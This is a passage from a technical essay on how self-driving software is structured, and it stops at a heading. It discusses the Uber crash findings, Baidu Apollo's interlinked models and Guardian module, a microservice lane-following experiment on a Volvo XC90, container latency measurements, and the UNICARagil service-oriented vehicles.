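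The contributing factors listed by the NTSB included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. People are bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and Uber made the job harder in autumn 2017 by going from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise affiliate, used two. Cameras in Uber's cars recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

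NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The software design and the management of operators were separate causes, but each made the other more dangerous. Action suppression relied on an attentive operator to handle emergencies, yet the car didn't warn her when suppression began. The warning came a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact. A good safety review should have found this problem without any knowledge of neural networks. It should also have questioned the missing crossing goal, since Uber trained its operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, and the operators routinely encountered this on test drives.

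Better staffing could have prevented the crash without any change to the software, and City Safety could have prevented it even with a distracted operator. The NTSB describes the second operator and City Safety as layers of safety redundancy, meaning separate protections against an accident. Uber had removed both protections by March 2018, although its software had many architectural layers.

### What Uber changed, and what a richer interface would need

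Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. City Safety now stayed on. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both command emergency braking. The company also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the limit on how fast deceleration could build from 5 to 20 m/s³, which would let the software reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds.

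The prediction software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber put a second operator back in each car, installed a camera system that detects when the driver looks away, and set up a separate safety department.

Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a version of the software from September 2018. This version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. Such replays are a benefit of separating sensing from the later stages. But the new version contained other changes too, so the test doesn't show which one made the difference. A test is also easier to pass when it is based on a crash that the developers have already studied. Uber found no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression,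 but only at speeds up to 25 mph.

Keeping the tracking history gives the prediction module more evidence from perception, but the changes the NTSB lists do not include passing on how uncertain the classification is. If perception had sent probabilities, such as 50 per cent bicycle, 30 per cent vehicle and 20 per cent pedestrian, along with a continuous track of the object moving to the right, prediction could have kept a crossing path among the possibilities. The planner could then have started to slow the car several seconds before impact, when moderate braking was still enough.

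Some researchers have instead made the interface narrower. Iberraken and Adouane point out that a full description of the scene may add needless complexity, because only a few of the detected objects usually matter. They describe a design in which a neural network estimates just 13 quantities, such as the car's angle to the road, and a conventional controller uses them to drive the car. It worked in a racing simulator but needs extending to handle complex and unpredictable situations. An interface like this is easier to test, but the controller gets no information about a hazard that does not affect any of the 13 quantities.

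Passing probabilities to the planner makes testing harder, because the planner has to weigh several possible futures for each object and developers have to test it with many combinations of probabilities instead of a short list of classes. The probabilities also have to be accurate. If the network gives "pedestrian" a 2 per cent chance in situations where the true figure is 20, the planner may carry on as it would with a wrong label. If the planner brakes for every small probability, it will produce the kind of false alarms that led Uber to suppress braking.

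## Component design: Baidu Apollo and its 28 models

A confidence score helps a later stage only if that stage's code was written for that kind of score. Keeping scores and code matched is hard in a car with dozens of neural networks. The best-documented example is Apollo, the driving software that the Chinese company Baidu has published as open source since 2017. Baidu builds Apollo from components with declared inputs and outputs. Because the code is public, outside researchers have counted its models and traced how they depend on one another.

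### Typed messages through Cyber RT

Apollo's components communicate through Cyber RT, which replaced the robotics middleware ROS in version 3.5. A component publishes messages on named channels and subscribes to the channels it needs. Perception, for example, publishes tracked obstacles on one channel and traffic-light colours on another.

In Apollo's *Getting started* example, the developer declares the type of each input message and writes a function that Cyber RT calls when messages arrive. A separate configuration file names the channels, so an integrator can connect the component to different channels without changing its code. Shared definition files list the fields of each message type. An obstacle message, for example, labels each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or one of several unknown kinds.

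A team can replace the pedestrian detector without changing the prediction component, as long as the message type stays the same. Engineers can also record the messages on every channel and replay them to reproduce a fault, as Cyber RT's documentation describes.

The component boundary does not isolate memory, however. Another configuration file assigns components to processes, and components in the same process share its memory. According to Apollo's *CyberRT FAQs*, components in the same process exchange messages directly by default, those in different processes use shared memory, and those on different computers use a network protocol. Engineers therefore have to achieve freedom from interference through how they assign components to processes and computers.

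### Following a traffic light to the planner

Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception*, written for version 2.0, describes how the software uses a high-definition map to locate traffic lights in camera images. The map records lanes, crossings and traffic lights to within centimetres. The software looks up the car's position on the map and retrieves four corner points for each light ahead. It projects these points into the images from a telephoto camera for distant lights and a wide-angle camera for close ones. It then selects the camera with the longest lens that shows all the lights, and discards any image whose timestamp does not closely match the projection.

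The projected box can miss the light because errors in the map, the car's position and the camera calibration shift it. A neural network therefore searches a larger region around the box and marks the light. Another network estimates a probability for each of red, yellow, green and black. The software reports the most probable colour if its probability is high enough, and otherwise reports black, meaning uncertain.

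Hand-written rules then correct the colour over time. If the current reading is uncertain, the software can repeat the last certain one. If yellow follows red, it reports red until it detects green. The planner subscribes to the result, together with predicted paths and the car's position and state.

The map makes traffic light detection much easier. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, a paper from Google, notes that a prior map also records what each light controls, which a camera image alone may not show. But a temporary light at roadworks is not on the map, so Apollo's networks would never search for it. The planner would not even receive an "unknown" report, which could have prompted it to stop.

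Apollo's lidar software uses the same map to remove buildings from the laser data, and some prediction models use it to estimate where vehicles will go at a junction. Peng, Yang and colleagues, whose study of Apollo appears below, warn that an outdated map may be a single point of failure. In ASIL decomposition terms, it is a possible common-cause failure, because combining camera and lidar detections gives little protection if the same wrong map has caused errors in both.

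### What researchers found in Apollo 5.0

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, found 28 models in the 621,324 lines of code in Apollo 5.0. They searched the code for the file types that each training framework produces, then inspected the results by hand. The models were used for traffic-light recognition, lane detection, obstacle detection and trajectory prediction. Because they came from several frameworks, including Caffe, PaddlePaddle and PyTorch, the developers had to maintain separate code for loading and running them. Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues (2024), in *Towards ML Integration*, note that perception in a driving system can easily contain more than 30 models, while most engineering methods still deal with one model at a time.

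Many of the 28 models were alternatives to one another. Four could detect obstacles in camera images, for example, and a developer chose between them in a configuration file. This made experiments easy, but it also let someone put an outdated model into a car without changing any code. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) looked at repairs in Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, and found fixes to configuration and environment settings in every module, including 35 in perception. A safety case for such a system has to cover its configuration files as well as its code and network weights.

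Peng and colleagues found three ways in which the models fed each other:

- One model's output became another's entire input. The boxes around traffic lights went to the network that recognised their colour.
- One model's output corrected another's. Detected lane lines helped to calibrate the camera, and the software used that calibration to adjust the obstacles found by a different network.
- Several outputs combined into one input. A prediction model used a vehicle's past movement from obstacle perception together with lane lines from lane perception.

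The link through camera calibration is the easiest to overlook. Retraining the lane network can change the estimated positions of pedestrians, but a developer has no obvious reason to retest those positions.

Hand-written code between the models filtered their results. It accepted a traffic light's colour only if the probability was at least 0.5. The confidence threshold was 0.95 for one lane model, 0.4 for the camera's obstacle detector and 0.1 for groups of lidar points. Users could change most of these thresholds. The wide range suggests that developers fitted each threshold to the scores of a particular network, since scores on a common scale would hardly need such different cut-offs.

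Apollo's automated tests executed only 33.9 per cent of this code's functions, 21.5 per cent of its lines and 13.3 per cent of its branches (the alternative routes at each decision). Perception had better coverage than the rest because the developers had put extra effort into a module that so much else depended on. Peng and colleagues also replayed about ten seconds of recorded driving. In perception and prediction, 35.5 per cent of the functions they logged ran at least once, on average almost 2,000 times each. In the other components, only 3.5 per cent ran.

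These figures describe software that Baidu has since revised several times. Even with higher coverage, tests could show, for example, that the code correctly compares a score with 0.4, but the choice of 0.4 would still need evidence from data.

### A retrained detector behind the same interface

Suppose the camera's obstacle detector keeps its threshold of 0.4 while developers retrain the network. The old network was overconfident: when it gave a region a score of 0.6, the region contained a pedestrian only 40 per cent of the time. The new network corrects this and gives those regions 0.4. It ranks all regions in the same order as before. On a test set with 1,000 pedestrians, the change might look like this:

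| Old score | New score | Pedestrians | Kept before | Kept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | 0.4 or more | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 to just under 0.6 | 0.25 to just under 0.4 | 70 | Yes | No |
| Under 0.4 | Under 0.25 | 30 | No | No |

The new scores are more accurate, but the number of missed pedestrians rises from 30 to 100. The message still has the same type and arrives on time. Average precision, a common measure of detectors, also stays the same because it depends on how the network ranks its detections. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would restore the old behaviour, but someone would have to know to do this and find every other place where code or a user's settings rely on the old scores.

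The tracker may not make up the loss, because a detector's misses tend to repeat from one image to the next.

With traffic lights, lower scores could have a worse effect. Suppose the light changes from green to red, and the retrained network gives red a probability of 0.45 where the old one gave 0.55. If the new network was also unsure about the yellow in between, the software reports black, and the correction rule can replace black with the last certain colour, which was green. The rule is meant for moments when a lorry blocks the view, but with the new network it could hide a red light for as long as the saved colour remains valid.

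*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect in an experiment on recorded street scenes. The system estimated distances from a pair of camera images, turned them into a cloud of points resembling lidar data, and passed the points and images to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. A change in training reduced the distance model's error from 1.28 to 1.21. Even after the detectors were retrained on the model's new output, average precision for cars fell from 39.91 to 38.75 on a scale of 0 to 100. For pedestrians within 20 metres, it fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with one of the two detector designs.

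To explain this, Wu and colleagues split the detector's excess error into parts. In simplified notation:

R(w) − R(w\*) = [R(w†) − R(w\*)] + [R(wₕ) − R(w†)] + [R(w) − R(wₕ)]

R is the expected error and w is the trained detector. The ideal detector is w\*, the best one that could use the distance model's output is w†, and the best one of the type the developers chose is wₕ. The brackets measure, in order, the error added by the distance model, by the chosen type of detector, and by training on limited data.

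The harm to car detection probably came from the distance model, which had become more accurate at close range but less accurate further away, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian result is more surprising because the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the distances had improved. But the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose points were now noisier. When it trained only on nearby people, the new distance model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

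The drop for cars is small, and another training run might have narrowed it. The pedestrian result is stronger evidence, and it shows that retraining everything downstream doesn't reliably fix the problem. Wu and colleagues suggest tightening the interface by calibrating outputs, so that a score of 0.4 always means that 40 per cent of such detections are correct. This would have prevented the threshold problem in the example above if the old network had also been calibrated, but not the loss for cars, which came from a change in where the errors occurred. A developer who swaps a model therefore needs to test the whole chain again, in addition to any re-approval regulators require.

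### Faults that span several modules

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often errors in different modules coincide. The researchers tested Pylot, a research system with separate perception, prediction, planning and control modules, in a driving simulator, using two existing tools to search for traffic situations in which the car crashed. They could not attribute 47 of the 98 collisions found by one tool, or 190 of the 265 found by the other, to a single module, typically because several modules had made errors beforehand.

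They also added random noise to one module's output at a time in 100 situations that Pylot had handled safely. Distorting the boxes around detected objects by up to 10 per cent caused failures in about 3 per cent of runs. Moving points on the predicted paths by up to half a metre caused failures in 17 per cent of runs, and moving them by up to a metre caused failures in 45 per cent.

The low figures suggest that the other modules absorb many small errors, but random noise probably understates the risk from a retrained model. A tracker can average out errors whose direction varies from image to image, but a new network may place every cyclist slightly too far to the right, which averaging would not correct. The collision counts also depend on how large a deviation the researchers counted as an error. They still give a strong reason to test modules together, because a safety case built only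 from the test results of individual modules would provide little evidence about many of these crashes.

### Messages that arrive late or out of order

Publish-subscribe communication lets a component send a message without specifying which components will read it or when. Messages on different channels can therefore arrive in an unexpected order. *Xronos* (2022) demonstrated this in Autoware.Auto, which used ROS. The planner stored the latest gear setting and computed a trajectory whenever the vehicle's motion data arrived, so the same two messages could produce different trajectories depending on which came first. Under heavy load, the messages arrived in many different orders and some disappeared.

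The sensors also run at different rates. Apollo's documentation for version 3.0 gives intervals of 10 milliseconds for radar, 33 for cameras and 100 for lidar. Software that combines sensor data can wait for messages with similar timestamps, which adds delay, or use the latest message from each sensor, which may mix old data with new. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes both approaches and notes that one common matching method performs badly when developers misjudge the timing of incoming messages.

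Unofficial guides to Cyber RT disagree about what triggers a component with several inputs. *Component 模块* states that the component waits for a new message on every channel, while *极越智驾方案-百度Apollo-Cyber RT 源码解读* states that a message on the first channel triggers it. The second account is more plausible. In the example configuration in *Component 模块*, the planner receives both predictions and routes, and Apollo computes a route only on request, so a planner that waited for a new route each time would hardly ever run. If the first channel is the trigger, the planner can run with old messages on the other channels, and its own code has to check the timestamps. An assessor would need to confirm the trigger in the source code before accepting any argument about reaction time.

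Middleware can add more delay than AI processing. On a vehicle running Autoware, *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision, including 369 in ROS 2 messaging. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels about 5 metres during the messaging delay alone. An alternative that kept only the newest data in shared memory cut average delays in camera and lidar processing by about 95 per cent, but a tracker that falls behind loses the images in between. The Autoware figure doesn't apply to Apollo, because Apollo's middleware, Cyber RT, already uses shared memory between processes.

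### Guardian

Apollo uses two modules to handle failures. Monitor checks the other modules and the hardware. Guardian, which Baidu added in version 3.0, sits between the control module and the vehicle interface. It normally passes commands through unchanged, but when Monitor reports a failure, Guardian blocks them and stops the car. Apollo's design calls for a slow stop if working ultrasonic sensors detect no obstacle and a hard stop if the sensors do not respond. Guardian also brakes hard if the driver ignores a crash warning for ten seconds.

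*Guardian 安全守护模块*, an unofficial guide to the code, describes Guardian as running every 10 milliseconds and taking over if it receives nothing from Monitor for 2.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 35 metres in that time. Guardian then applies 25 or 50 per cent braking and straightens the steering, which is questionable on a bend because the car could leave its lane. In the version described, temporary code overrides the ultrasonic readings, so a nearby obstacle no longer makes Guardian brake harder.

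Guardian reacts when software or hardware stops working, so a missed pedestrian does not trigger it. Separating Guardian from Monitor helps if Monitor crashes, because Guardian detects that Monitor's messages have stopped. But Guardian is itself a Cyber RT component, so a failure of the middleware or the computer could disable both Guardian and the modules it is meant to back up.

Other researchers have tried to add what is missing. *Safety-Aware Deployment Synthesis and Trade-Off Analysis of Apollo Autonomous Driving Platform* (Terzimehić, Barner and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that adds safety patterns to an unsafe baseline design and assesses how they affect performance and development effort. The tool was tried on a model of Apollo. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) applies runtime monitors to Apollo's perception, where cameras, lidar and radar each have a sub-module that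 detects and tracks obstacles before a fusion step combines the results. An advantage of these separate components is that a monitor can compare their messages before fusion hides a disagreement, such as an obstacle that the lidar sub-module reports and the camera sub-module does not.

### Baidu's move to a large model

Baidu now describes its sixth-generation Apollo system as a combination of a large driving model called ADFM, vehicle hardware and a safety architecture, rather than as a collection of small models. Baidu says the system perceives its surroundings quickly through cameras and lidar, learns trajectories from human driving, and uses a vision-language model to interpret city scenes. Waymo has also moved towards fewer, larger models.

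Training more of the chain together could remove some of the dependence that Peng and colleagues found, because later parts of a model can adapt to changes in earlier ones without a developer resetting thresholds. Wu and colleagues caution that joint training does not solve every problem, since the tasks inside a system can have conflicting aims. Joint training may also leave engineers with fewer intermediate messages to record, compare and check.

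Baidu also lists ten kinds of redundancy, including duplicate steering, braking, computing and power systems, and a six-level strategy for bringing the car to a safe state. Most of these protect against broken equipment. Of those listed, only redundant perception could detect a pedestrian the large model misses, and only if it doesn't rely on the same model.

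## Microservice design: a lane-following function at Chalmers

Apollo's components can share a process, so a crash in one component can bring down the others. Each microservice runs in its own process. Lotz and Vogelsang tried this style at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where they rebuilt an existing lane-following function as four services and ran it on a Volvo XC90.

### Four services on a Volvo XC90

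The function used OpenDLV, an open-source collection of microservices for self-driving vehicles. OpenDLV defines a standard set of messages, so a service can request a steering angle without depending on a particular make of car. Each service ran in a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs and isolates them from other programs. Containers on one computer share its operating system kernel, so a kernel failure stops them all. One configuration file listed the four containers, and a single command started them.

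The camera proxy took images from a network camera and wrote each one, with a timestamp, to a block of shared memory. The lane detection service locked this memory, copied the newest image and released the lock. The service skipped images when it was slower than the camera and waited for the next one when it was faster.

The service detected lanes with classical image processing. An edge detector marked sharp changes in brightness, and a Hough transform found the straight lines that best fitted the marks. The service then calculated points along the middle of the lane and sent them by UDP multicast, which delivers one message to many receivers without confirming that it arrived. None of this involved a trained neural network, so the case is evidence about the microservice style but not about how to assure an AI component within it.

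The lane follower turned the points into steering and acceleration requests. It also compared timestamps from different stages of the chain so it could warn the driver and switch the function off if images stopped arriving on time. Finally, the CAN proxy translated the requests into messages for the CAN bus, the network that links a car's controllers. The controllers handled these messages the same way as the driver's inputs, so any extra limit on what the software could request had to be applied earlier in the chain.

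The timestamp check can detect a frozen camera or a stalled detector, but not when the software mistakes a repaired crack for a lane marking in a fresh image. The shared memory also weakens the separation between containers. A detector that crashed while holding the lock could stop the camera proxy from writing new images, unless the developers had designed the lock to recover.

### Strengths, weaknesses and seven design faults

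Lotz and Vogelsang list three strengths: services are easy to reuse, they can run in several copies, and separate teams can develop, test and install them. They cite Vogelsang's earlier finding that developers of vehicle functions knew about only half of their functions' dependencies. Declared messages make some of these dependencies visible, though they would not have revealed Apollo's link between lane detection and pedestrian positions.

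The main weakness is that complexity moves from the modules to the connections between them. A small service is easy to test alone, but testing how dozens of them interact is much harder. Carmakers would also have to reorganise teams that they now divide by area, such as powertrain and chassis, and pay for extra memory and computing power. The many open interfaces also give attackers more possible ways in.

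The study then took a list of 11 common faults in microservice designs, based on the experience of 72 developers in other industries, and judged seven of them relevant to cars.

| Design fault | What goes wrong | What the Chalmers team did |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic dependency | Services depend on each other in a loop | Kept data flowing one way |
| Wrong cuts | Teams divide software by technical layer instead of by task | Gave each service one task |
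| Shared storage | Several services use the same stored data | Put a lock on the shared images |
| Unversioned interfaces | A service receives data in a format it does not expect | Labelled each container with its code version |
| Inappropriate intimacy | One service uses another's private data | Avoided global variables |
| Shared libraries | Services depend on a common copy of some code | Put a separate copy in each container |
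| Too many services | The system becomes too large to maintain | Stopped at four |

Some of these remedies would be harder to apply to a complete driving system. Prediction and planning in city traffic form a natural loop, which lane following does not have. Separate copies of a library let teams update their services at different times, but a bug in the library is still in every copy. All of OpenDLV's messages pass through one communication library, so that library is a possible source of common-cause failure.

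Lotz and Vogelsang report that the function worked as planned and met its requirements. They give no measured delays, lane-keeping errors or failure rates, and they did not inject faults to see how the services would respond. The study supports their claim that the style is feasible but offers little evidence about its safety.

### Retraining one service and comparing two versions

Developers retrain neural networks often, while the code around them may change slowly. With microservices, a team can retrain a pedestrian detector, package it in a container with the exact libraries it needs, and replace only that container, subject to any approval the rules require.

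A team can also run two versions of a service on the same input. At Chalmers, Lotz and Vogelsang could test different versions of a service without major changes to the rest of the system. In a design like theirs, a new detector could read the same camera memory as the old one while only the old one's output reached the lane follower. The engineers would have to match the two outputs by timestamp, because a slower version skips images that a faster one processes. Running both also takes processor time from the version in control. The comparison shows only what the new detector would have reported, not how the car would have driven with it, because each later image depends on how the old version steered.

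A replacement model also has to be fast enough once it is in the vehicle. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the median computing time of DriveVA, a driving model, met a 1.2-second deadline in a parked vehicle. During driving, the median delay from sensor data to finished plan was 1.5 seconds, because it also took time to get data to the model and the plan out of it. Laboratory measurements of computing time can therefore rule out a model that is too slow, but they are not enough to accept a new one.

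### What a cloned service protects against

During the vehicle test, Lotz and Vogelsang started a second copy of the lane detection service and ran both at once. They suggest that running copies could also improve safety. Differences between the outputs of copies on identical hardware would reveal errors, and another component would select which copy's output to use.

Running a clone protects against only some failures. If two computers each break down on one trip in 10,000, and the breakdowns are independent, both fail on one trip in 100 million. But if a neural network fails to detect the lane in one of every 1,000 scenes on wet nights, its clone repeats the error, so the pair still fails in one scene in 1,000, and their outputs match. Catching that error takes a differently built detector or another kind of sensor. Even when a hardware fault makes the clones' outputs differ, the outputs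 alone may not show which is wrong.

Cloning is more useful for keeping a service available. *An Availability Management Framework for Microservice-Based Safety-Critical CIoT Systems* (Siddiqui and Khendek, 2026) tests this on a laboratory system for remote driving. The system's services ran under Kubernetes, a cloud-computing orchestrator that starts containers and restarts them when they crash. A remote station sent the vehicle a speed command every 100 milliseconds through a relay service. The researchers overloaded the relay's memory until it crashed.

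After the first crash, commands stopped for 2.67 seconds. A car at 50 km/h would travel 37 metres in that time. By the fifth crash the interruption had grown to 83 seconds, because Kubernetes waits longer before each restart of a container that keeps failing. A vehicle could not rely on this restart policy, though it is sensible on a web server, where constant restarts waste resources.

Siddiqui and Khendek then added a learned monitor that watched memory and processor use. When it detected abnormal use, the system started a second relay and shut down the first only when the replacement was ready. In five runs, the longest gap near the switch was 1.05 seconds, which was within the test system's normal variation. Gaps reached 1.09 seconds even when nothing was wrong, so the network was poorly suited to commands that a car needs every tenth of a second.

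The experiment also favoured cloning, because the overload came from outside and ended when the first relay shut down, so the second was never exposed to it. If a camera image made a detector crash, a clone that received the same image would probably crash too. The monitor needed 18 to 27 seconds to confirm a problem, which is too slow for a sudden failure. In an earlier offline test, a version of the monitor trained only under normal operating conditions missed more than half of the anomalies under heavier load.

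### How much delay containers add

Containers themselves add little overhead. Wen, Rickert and colleagues (2024), in *Virtualization & Microservice Architecture for Software-Defined Vehicles*, measured a loss of 0 to 5 per cent in processor, memory and network performance, and 5 to 15 per cent in disk performance. They also divided Autoware into 10, 16 and 26 containers and found little effect on its performance.

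In a more detailed test, Betz, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software*, put Autoware's 191 ROS 2 nodes, or separate processing units, into eight containers. The software drove a simulated route in Tokyo 100 times in each arrangement. The researchers timed one chain, which ran from lidar data through localisation (estimating the car's position) and planning to the control command. These are the delays on one of their two computers, in milliseconds:

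| Arrangement | Average | 99th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No containers | 195 | 516 | 1,438 |
| One container | 185 | 301 | 554 |
| Eight containers | 179 | 383 | 903 |

Containers slightly reduced the average delay and greatly reduced the longest one. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of these reductions. The simulation contained no other traffic, so it put less load on perception than a real street would. Even so, the lowest average delay was well above the 100 milliseconds that Betz and colleagues cite as typically acceptable.

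With eight containers, computing took 48 of the 179 milliseconds and sending messages took 3. For the other 128, data waited for a node's timer. Many ROS 2 nodes store an incoming message and process it only when their next timer goes off. If service i runs every Tᵢ milliseconds and computes for Cᵢ milliseconds, and the timers are not synchronised, the delays through the chain are:

average = Σ (Tᵢ / 2 + Cᵢ)

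worst case = Σ (Tᵢ + Cᵢ)

A chain of four services that each run every 50 milliseconds and compute for 20 would take 180 milliseconds on average and 280 at worst. Halving the computing time would only reduce the average to 140. If each message triggered the next service directly, the original chain would take 80 milliseconds plus the time to send the messages.

These results seem to contradict *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, which attributed 369 of Autoware's 522 milliseconds to messaging. Part of the difference comes from the amount of data. That test used a real vehicle with seven cameras and lidar scans of 115,200 points, while Betz and colleagues observed messages of no more than about 128 kilobytes. The two studies probably also define messaging differently. The vehicle test's communication time for planning, 112 of 119 milliseconds, is high for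 a stage that exchanges fairly small messages, and it may include waiting that Betz and colleagues counted separately.

### Complexity moves to integration

Adding up the time limits of individual services often fails to give a guarantee for the whole car, even if every service meets its own limit. *A Survey of Timing Variability in Microservice-Based Software-Defined Vehicles* (Vattes, Mostafaei and Meratnia, 2026) explains why. Two services that never exchange a message can still slow each other down if they share a processor. A burst of camera data can form a queue in front of a service that is working normally, and a service that combines several inputs may have to wait for the slowest. Orchestrators and monitoring tools also use processor time. Reserved processor time and scheduled networks reduce these effects, but Vattes and colleagues conclude that they can't fully contain them.

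Among n services, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could interact, or 6 pairs for the Chalmers function and 325 for Autoware in 26 containers. Most pairs never communicate, but an integrator has to establish which ones can affect each other through shared hardware. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly argues, from experience with racing cars, that writing one ROS 2 node is simple but making a whole system perform well at 75 metres per second requires careful design.

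Orchestrators add another dependency. Karimi and Abdollahzadeh Barforoush (2023), in *Proposing a Dynamic Executive Microservices Architecture Model for AI Systems*, warn that managing communication among many services can become a point of failure. *A CODECO Case Study and Initial Validation for Edge Orchestration* (2025), which deals with mobile robots, notes that Kubernetes simplifies deploying ROS 2 services but isn't optimised for real-time robotics.

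Several industry projects are trying to supply the missing foundation. SOAFEE is a consortium of carmakers, suppliers and chip companies that adapts cloud methods to vehicles. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Open AD Kit*, SOAFEE's first published design is a version of Autoware divided into containers. An introductory exercise from Arm uses one container for simulation, one for planning and control, and one for display. The Autoware Foundation says SOAFEE's reference version of Linux can run containers directly on the hardware or inside virtual machines. Embedded Computing Design's *The Open AD Kit Blueprint is Accelerating SDV Development Across the Industry* reported plans for a second version after the CES trade fair in January 2026, and listed safety-certified environments as later work.

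Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source middleware project for powerful vehicle computers, is aimed more directly at safety certification. The German automotive industry association VDA announced its first public release, version 0.5, in November 2025 and expected a full release in 2026. The developers withdrew version 0.6 because some modules were incompatible, an integration problem of the kind Lotz and Vogelsang anticipated. AEEmobility reported version 0.8 on 31 July 2026. The project describes that version as still at QM, the level below any ASIL, and as a step towards a certifiable version 1.0, "not the certification itself". Version 0.9 then added a service to manage configuration across the platform. A carmaker could not put S-CORE into a production vehicle as it stands; Ahmann (2026), in *Eclipse S-CORE and AoUs to the Operating System*, calls it a generic foundation for commercial products.

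### A delay budget for four services

A delay budget gives each service a share of the time between sensing and action. The Autoware vehicle test provides realistic figures for a four-stage chain run without containers. The distances below are for a car at 50 km/h.

| Stage | Average (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) | Longest measured (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing sensor data | 91 | 127 | 250 |
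| Localisation | 31 | 67 | 260 |
| Perception | 281 | 396 | 515 |
| Planning | 119 | 198 | 392 |
| Sum | 522 | 789 | 1,418 |
| Distance travelled | 7.2 m | 11.0 m | 19.7 m |

Firm braking would take another 12 metres, so the car would need about 19 metres to stop on average and about 32 in the slowest case. Both figures leave out the distance travelled while the sensors capture data and the brakes respond. The lidar scanned ten times a second, so a pedestrian who stepped out just after a scan could be missed for up to 100 milliseconds, in which the car would travel 1.4 metres.

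The sums for the slower cases assume that all four stages are slow at once. If their delays varied independently, the measured standard deviations would combine as follows:

σ = √(26² + 18² + 39² + 41²) ≈ 64 ms

The 95th percentile of the whole chain would then be roughly 630 milliseconds instead of 789. But stages on a shared computer can easily slow down at the same time, for example when a crowded street increases the work for both perception and planning, so an engineer should not rely on the lower figure.

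The 1,418-millisecond figure comes from five ten-minute runs, so it is not a guaranteed maximum, and a longer test might have produced a longer delay. Mathematical methods can calculate upper limits, but *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) finds that their assumptions usually suit driving software poorly. The methods require a fairly well-known maximum computing time for each task, and they tend to leave out hardware other than the main processor, such as the graphics processors that run neural networks.

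A software crash would far exceed the budget. A restart that took 2.67 seconds, as in the remote-driving test, would add 37 metres, so the car needs a fallback that is already running.

Since nobody can guarantee a maximum delay, the software has to enforce a limit while the car is driving. It could do this by building on the Chalmers timestamp check. If every message carries the time of the original sensor reading, the last service can calculate the age of the data behind each command and call the fallback when the data is too old. A limit of 600 milliseconds would probably trigger the fallback often on this vehicle, while a limit of 1.4 seconds would let the car travel almost 20 metres on old data at 50 km/h.

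## Service-oriented design: the UNICARagil vehicles

A timestamp shows how old a message is, but not how reliable its contents are. Researchers on the German project UNICARagil wanted each service to send an estimate of its own quality along with its data. They also designed the software so it could switch data sources during a drive.

### Four vehicles built from scratch

UNICARagil ran from 2018 to 2023 with funding from the federal research ministry. Eight universities and a group of mostly small companies built a shuttle, a taxi, a delivery vehicle and a family car on a common platform. No carmaker took part, so the engineers did not have to fit their design around existing vehicle software. In *UNICARagil* (2021), van Kempen, Woopen and Eckstein describe four kinds of computer in each vehicle:

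- Each sensor module has a computer that runs AI-based object detectors on data from a lidar, two radars and several cameras.
- The "cerebrum" combines the results from all the sensor modules with a detailed map and plans a trajectory.
- The "brainstem" makes the vehicle follow the trajectory and monitors the whole system.
- Each wheel has a computer for its own motor, brake and steering.

The brainstem has to keep working after a fault, so it uses a "duo-duplex" design. This normally means two pairs of processors. The processors in each pair check each other, and the second pair takes over if the two in the first pair disagree. The brainstem can also stop the vehicle in a safe place at any time. It does this with simple sensors in the platform, so the stop does not depend on the AI detectors or the cerebrum.

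### Requirements, guarantees and an orchestrator

The services run on middleware called the Automotive Service-oriented Software Architecture (ASOA). Developers declare each service's inputs as "requirements" and its outputs as "guarantees", each with a fixed message type. A pedestrian detector, for example, requires images and guarantees a list of objects.

When the vehicle starts, the services have no connections. A central program, the orchestrator, links each requirement to a matching guarantee, starts the services that the current operating mode needs, and pauses others to free computing power. Kampmann (2024) calls this runtime integration in *A dynamic service-oriented software architecture for the automotive domain*. Only the orchestrator has information about the whole system, so engineers who add a function have to adapt the orchestrator but can leave most other services unchanged.

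*Modern Middlewares for Automated Vehicles* (Klüner, Molz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the appeal of service-oriented design with a car that uses long-range cameras to drive itself on motorways and short-range cameras to park. To drive itself in a city, the car needs both sets. In a conventional car, each function has its own control unit and messages follow fixed routes, so adding city driving might require a larger unit, another gateway or more network capacity. In a service-oriented car, the driving software could subscribe to the parking cameras, provided that the network can carry the images. One advantage of the conventional design is that functions on separate units do not compete for processor time.

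The orchestrator is a single point of failure. In Kampmann's design it can run redundantly, which protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the orchestrator's logic.

ASOA's timing is also a weakness. Van Kempen, Lampe and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOtech.agil*, judge that microservices are currently too slow and too demanding for the vehicle itself, and offer ASOA as the alternative. But they describe ASOA as only "semi-deterministic", because the operating system, the network and the DDS middleware all affect when messages arrive. A test that passes once may therefore fail when repeated with the same inputs.

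### Quality information alongside the data

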